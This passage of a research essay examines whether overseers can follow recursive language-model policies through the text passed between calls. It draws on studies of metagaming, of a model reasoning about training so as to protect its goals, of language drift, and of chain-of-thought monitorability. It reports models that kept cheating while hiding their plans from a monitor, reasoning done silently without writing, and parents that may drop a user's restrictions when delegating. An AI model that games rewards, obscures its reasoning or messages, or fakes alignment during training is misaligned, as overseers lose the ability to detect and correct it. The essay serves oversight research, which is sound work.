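*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about the test or its grading instead of the task. Elaborate reasoning of this kind had appeared in some scenarios by the end of OpenAI's capabilities-focused reinforcement learning. It made it hard to tell even whether the model thought it was in training. A model could also recognise a test of its conduct but wrongly conclude that the graders wanted it to follow every instruction, including the dangerous ones.

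*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally reasons that its present actions may become training material and so shape later models. For example, it may avoid a bad action because training could reinforce it and make similar actions more common. Højmark and Newman found this reasoning while reading records of routine tests at Apollo Research. Nobody had prompted it, and the test environments did not mention training.

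In the examples Højmark and Newman found, the model seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, keep its goals, and act on them later. Their best guess is that this behaviour developed from metagaming and reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. They base this on reading many records, not on an experiment that varied the training.

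For a recursive policy, such reasoning would belong with drift in aims, which a comparison of its splits with human ones would not reveal.

### From one agent to a tree

None of these findings comes from a policy trained to delegate, and such a policy could behave better or worse. It could behave worse because Anthropic's models were trained for good conduct as well as for tasks, while Gandhi and colleagues trained their policies only for the benchmarks. Their starting models did have some general training in following instructions. But their policies are small, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and their tasks offered little opportunity for serious misconduct, so a recursive policy could also behave better. In the crafting game, for instance, the player always has enough ingredients, so the policy never has to choose between failing and breaking a rule.

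The shape of the tree could matter as well. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 what the model had seen during the incident, one piece at a time and without the history of the run. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the copy that had worked on the task. A helper that starts with an empty context might therefore notice what its parent has explained away. Helpers in the crafting and research experiments also stop after 25 steps, which gives them less time to commit to a mistaken idea.

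A helper receives only the information its parent gives it. A parent that has wrongly concluded that a target is fictional can pass this on as fact, or leave out a restriction that the user gave to the root. The helper may then do something harmful while carrying out a request that looks reasonable. In an HCH tree, a person could cause the same problem by mistake, but a policy trained on the final answer may also learn to leave out restrictions that make the answer harder to reach.

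There is a little evidence about agents that delegate. After the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records, including logs of sub-agents, and found no other case of similar or greater severity. This is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic first screened the records for signs of internet access, so the search would have missed misconduct that stayed within the tree of agents and sub-agents.

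## Whether the text passed between calls keeps its plain meaning

An overseer can follow a tree of calls only by reading its text. Suppose she reads that the archivist's model asked a copy of itself whether any letter in a batch mentions a fault, and the copy replied "Yes, certain." If the words have their ordinary meaning, she can check the reply against the letters, and object if the request made no sense. If the copies have come to use "certain" for any hint of a fault, she will accept a reply she should have questioned. Anyone who judges single subcalls, such as the raters of book summaries or the model that graded helpers on long transcripts, depends on the words keeping their ordinary meaning.

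The record can mislead her in two ways. A node may reason without writing it down, so that she sees a plain request but not its purpose. Or the request may mean something to the child that it does not mean to her. Most recent research concerns unwritten reasoning inside a single model, but the condition that messages be plain applies to the text passed between calls.

### What a fresh context rules out

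A subcall should be easier to judge than a line in one long transcript, because the model answering it reads only that request. A model writing a single transcript can base each line on anything earlier in it, including text unrelated to the step it appears to be carrying out. Yang and colleagues compared what models learn in the two situations.

The task was to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which is shortened to 6, and adding 1 gives 7. Two small networks of the same design were trained on the same worked calculations. One read the whole transcript so far, while the other, the recursive model, read only the text of the current call.

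Both were almost perfect on new expressions whose transcripts were no longer than those in training, at most 595 tokens. On longer ones they came apart:

| Transcript length compared with the training limit | Recursive model | Whole-transcript model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 2.5 to 3 times | 95.7% | 6.2% |
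| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

With ten possible digits, guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The recursive model lost accuracy on the longest transcripts because some individual calls were longer than any it had trained on.

Yang and colleagues planted shortcuts to find out what the whole-transcript model had learned instead of the calculation. In one test, a value returned deep inside the calculation always equalled the final answer during training, but afterwards it no longer did. The whole-transcript model then gave the right answer 7.0% of the time and the planted value 92.7% of the time, while the recursive model was right 87.3% of the time. In another test, the answer during training depended on whether it came at an even or an odd position in the transcript. Across six such tests, the whole-transcript model scored between 0.3% and 14.7%, and the recursive model between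 86.0% and 99.7%.

Someone reading the whole-transcript model's work during training would have seen correct steps followed by a correct answer and assumed that the steps produced the answer.

### The argument in outline

Let *x* be the whole transcript up to some point, and let v(*x*) be the part that belongs to the call in progress. A rule for choosing the next token is invariant if it makes the same choice for any two transcripts with the same v(*x*). The recursive model receives only v(*x*) as input, so any rule it learns is invariant.

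Yang and colleagues assume that training finds the shortest rule that fits the examples, with length measured in bits. They prove that if

length of the whole-transcript rule < length of the shortest fitting rule that reads only v(*x*),

then the whole-transcript rule is not invariant. It will answer at least one subproblem correctly inside a training transcript and wrongly when the same subproblem stands alone. The proof is short. If the rule were invariant, it would make the same choices when given v(*x*) in place of *x*. It would then itself be a fitting rule that needs only v(*x*), and the shortest such rule could not be longer than it.

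The whole-transcript model fails because a shorter rule that happens to fit is available to it. Yang and colleagues also prove that the model can represent the recursive rule with a constant-factor increase in size, so it does not fail for lack of ability.

The recursive model has a matching guarantee. Once it has learned to handle a particular call, it will handle the identical call correctly in any other tree, however deep. The guarantee does not cover requests it has never received.

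### Why a private code passes the same test

Because each child is isolated, an overseer knows what information it had, apart from whatever it learned in training. If a reply about the bridge names an engineer, the overseer doesn't have to search the other 2,210 nodes for where the child might have got the name.

But an invariant child does not have to use words in their ordinary sense. If the word "blue" in a request always led the child to look for faults, the child would still treat identical requests identically, and so would satisfy the theorem.

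Nothing in these experiments pushed the models towards a code either. They learned from correct transcripts that a program had written, including the wording of each call, so no parent was rewarded for how it phrased a child's task. Under outcome reward, a parent's phrasing becomes more likely whenever it helps the tree succeed. Isolation makes that phrasing matter more, because the child can learn about the rest of the tree only from its request. If telling the child more would help, the parent has to put the extra information in the same few lines that the overseer reads.

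### Agents that learned to talk to each other

Researchers encountered this problem, which they called language drift, years before recursive language models. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook trained two programs to bargain over a set of objects, first on human conversations and then by practising to get the best deal. When training updated both programs at once, their language diverged from human language, so the team held one fixed. Freezing the helper in a recursive language model serves the same purpose.

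In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019), Lee, Cho and Kiela studied a case closer to a parent and its helper. One agent translated French into English, a second translated the English into German, and the reward depended on the German. The English could change as long as the second agent could use it, and it drifted away from ordinary English. Rewarding text to which a language model assigned high probability helped to keep the English grammatical. The agents conveyed the intended meaning best when the English also had to match a picture.

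Modern training usually includes a better safeguard than a test of fluency. The penalty for moving away from the starting model depends on what the node has read, so it discourages writing "certain" after a mere hint even though "certain" is a perfectly good English word. How much it discourages this depends on its weight, β. Suppose the starting model would write "certain" after a hint 5% of the time and "possible" otherwise, and training raises the first figure to 90%. The penalty for that one word in one report is

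β × [0.9 log(0.9/0.05) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.95)] ≈ 2.4β.

The new usage has to raise the success rate by about 12 percentage points to offset the KL penalty when β is 0.05, but only by a quarter of a point when β is 0.001, as it was for DeepSeek-R1.

Large language models will plausibly drift less than those early agents did, because they start with a full command of English and a plain request already works on a helper that knows the language equally well. To take hold, a private word would have to succeed at least as often as plain English. If the two succeed equally often, the reward doesn't favor either. This makes drift less likely to begin, but it gives no reason to expect a useful private meaning to disappear once it has arisen.

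The loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues is the closest direct test of messages between calls to one model. The summaries remained fluent English, but their tone came to indicate the applicant's nationality.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Helpers' reports became less useful when Wu, Liu and colleagues trained with a shared reward, but helpers' labels mostly stayed accurate when Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab trained only on the root's text. Neither experiment compared how the receiving node interpreted a message with how an outside reader interpreted it.

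### Reasoning as a message to oneself

There is much more evidence about chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. A chain of thought is also a kind of message. The same weights write it and then read it, and an ordinary outcome reward trains the writing and the reading together. If that were enough to produce a private language, one should appear in chains of thought.

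Up to 2025, models' written reasoning mostly kept its plain meaning under reinforcement learning. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper from December 2025, measured how well a second model could detect particular behaviours by reading the first model's reasoning. Its score multiplies the share of cases with the behaviour that the reader catches by the share of cases without it that the reader clears. Reinforcement learning did not materially lower this score, even for the largest models of the time. This result is probably the best evidence that outcome reward can leave text readable when writer and reader learn together.

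Evidence from long chains of thought does not transfer completely to a tree of calls. A reader can catch misconduct in a long chain of thought even if many of its words have shifted in meaning, because the same intention tends to show in several places. But a request to a helper may be only two lines long, and a change in the meaning of one word can change the whole task.

Rewards applied to the reasoning itself have worked less well. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming tasks in which it sometimes cheated and openly wrote that it was going to. They then lowered the reward whenever a second model found such a plan in the reasoning. Under strong pressure from this penalty, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

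Developers could make the same mistake with a recursive policy's messages. A judge that fails a parent for writing a bad request trains it to write requests that the judge does not recognise as bad. This is a problem for the node-local scores that otherwise look most promising, especially when the judge can see only the words. A judge that also checks a helper's report against the letters is harder to satisfy with wording alone.

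In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), a large group from several laboratories and institutes, called readable reasoning an opportunity for safety that may be fragile. They asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Their caution applies to any text that stays readable because nothing has yet made it lose its plain meaning.

The text passed between calls might lose its plain meaning if models get better at choosing what their reasoning reveals. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at this. Larger models were somewhat better, but the ability fell quickly with more training after the first stage. Eight months later, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, also from OpenAI, found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase the ability.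 These findings are in tension, and the effect may depend on the kind of training as well as the amount.

In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), recent models were also better than older ones at leaving out specified content when told to, though they struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. Messages between calls are far shorter, so their length offers little protection against such omissions.

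### Work that leaves no text

A model can also avoid writing anything. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported in December 2026 that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, including the need to write out hard reasoning. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

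AISI gave models mathematics problems and allowed no written working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had solved only problems that would take about six minutes or less.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested a wider range of tasks, most of which required the model to write the answer first. It estimated how long a person takes to do tasks that the model gets right half the time. Fitting a curve gave 2.5 hours, but Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the task sets, so there were too few failures to determine the curve. Adding ten imaginary sets of very long tasks, with a score of zero on each, lowered the estimate to 19 minutes.

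The final judgment was probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. As one reader objected, the answer depends on the invented tasks. Astra's abilities were very uneven. It could follow a chain of ten lookups without an error, but it solved only 31% of the sudoku puzzles.

Even the low end of that range is about as long as a worker's whole turn in Ought's version of HCH. That worker also thinks without writing. When the archivist sorts her letters by date, her copies receive the batches but not her reasons for sorting them that way. Unwritten reasoning inside a node is therefore compatible with HCH, because HCH's safety comes from knowing who is doing the thinking. With a model trained on outcomes, nobody knows this in advance, and the written reasoning was one of the few ways to find out. Losing it mainly affects the condition that the overseer must know what the model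 knows.

It also makes the tree less informative. A model that can follow ten reasoning steps without writing them out doesn't need to delegate them, so work that an older model would have spread over several visible calls can happen unseen inside one node.

### Where the silent ability comes from

Outcome reward does not seem to be the main cause. OpenAI's November study found that models reason better without writing when the base model, before any reinforcement learning, has lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. It is

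exp(−average log probability of each actual token),

so a model that gives every token in a text a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. Developers work hard to lower this number, because it goes with almost everything else that they want from a model. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathered further evidence that the two are strongly correlated.

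OpenAI found that some architectural changes also help. Press reports describe Astra as a looped transformer, which passes text through the same layers several times before it produces a token and so does more of its work before writing anything. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on the model, quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. In its November study, OpenAI concluded that written reasoning will become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent.

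Training a recursive policy on imitation or approval instead of outcome reward would therefore not make the reasoning inside each node visible again. A developer who trained every split on human examples would still start from a base model that can do much of its reasoning without writing it out. The choice of reward matters more for the messages between nodes, because they have to be text however much the model can work out internally.

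Even there, text can have effects that its meaning does not explain. As part of the estimate of Astra's abilities, researchers added a row of counting numbers to the end of each question. The numbers carried no information about the problem, but adding 500 of them raised the score on competition mathematics from 77% to about 89%. On another test, adding ten numbers lowered the score by 14 percentage points.

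The numbers were in the question, where a parent's request to a child would be. A parent trained on the final answer could learn to pad its requests in this way, and an overseer would then see text that had no apparent purpose but changed how well the child worked. The padding would not be deceptive, and a person could discover its effect by deleting the numbers and running the call again, but not by reading the request alone.

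### Rewarding text for being informative

If text can become less readable, developers might train for readability directly. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for its mutual information with the model's output, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. This stage uses no monitor, so the model can't learn to fool one. Bakker and Anwar tested it on three models after other training had made their reasoning less readable, for instance by compressing it. In all three, the reasoning became more informative to readers again. In models whose reasoning had not been damaged, the extra stage also helped monitors predict unsafe answers.

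The same reward could apply to a request and what the helper then does with it. A parent would earn more reward if its wording made the helper's work predictable, and less if the wording left the real task unstated.

However, mutual information does not protect the plain meaning of the text passed between calls, because it stays the same when one set of words replaces another, as long as each new word stands for one old one. If every node swapped "certain" and "possible", the requests and reports would be as informative as before to anyone who knew about the swap. Readers did improve in Bakker and Anwar's experiments, presumably because the models still wrote ordinary English and the easiest way to be more informative was to say more in it. But mutual information would give a policy whose words had already changed meaning no reason to change them back. That reason could only come from a reader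 who had not trained with the tree and who took the words in their usual sense.
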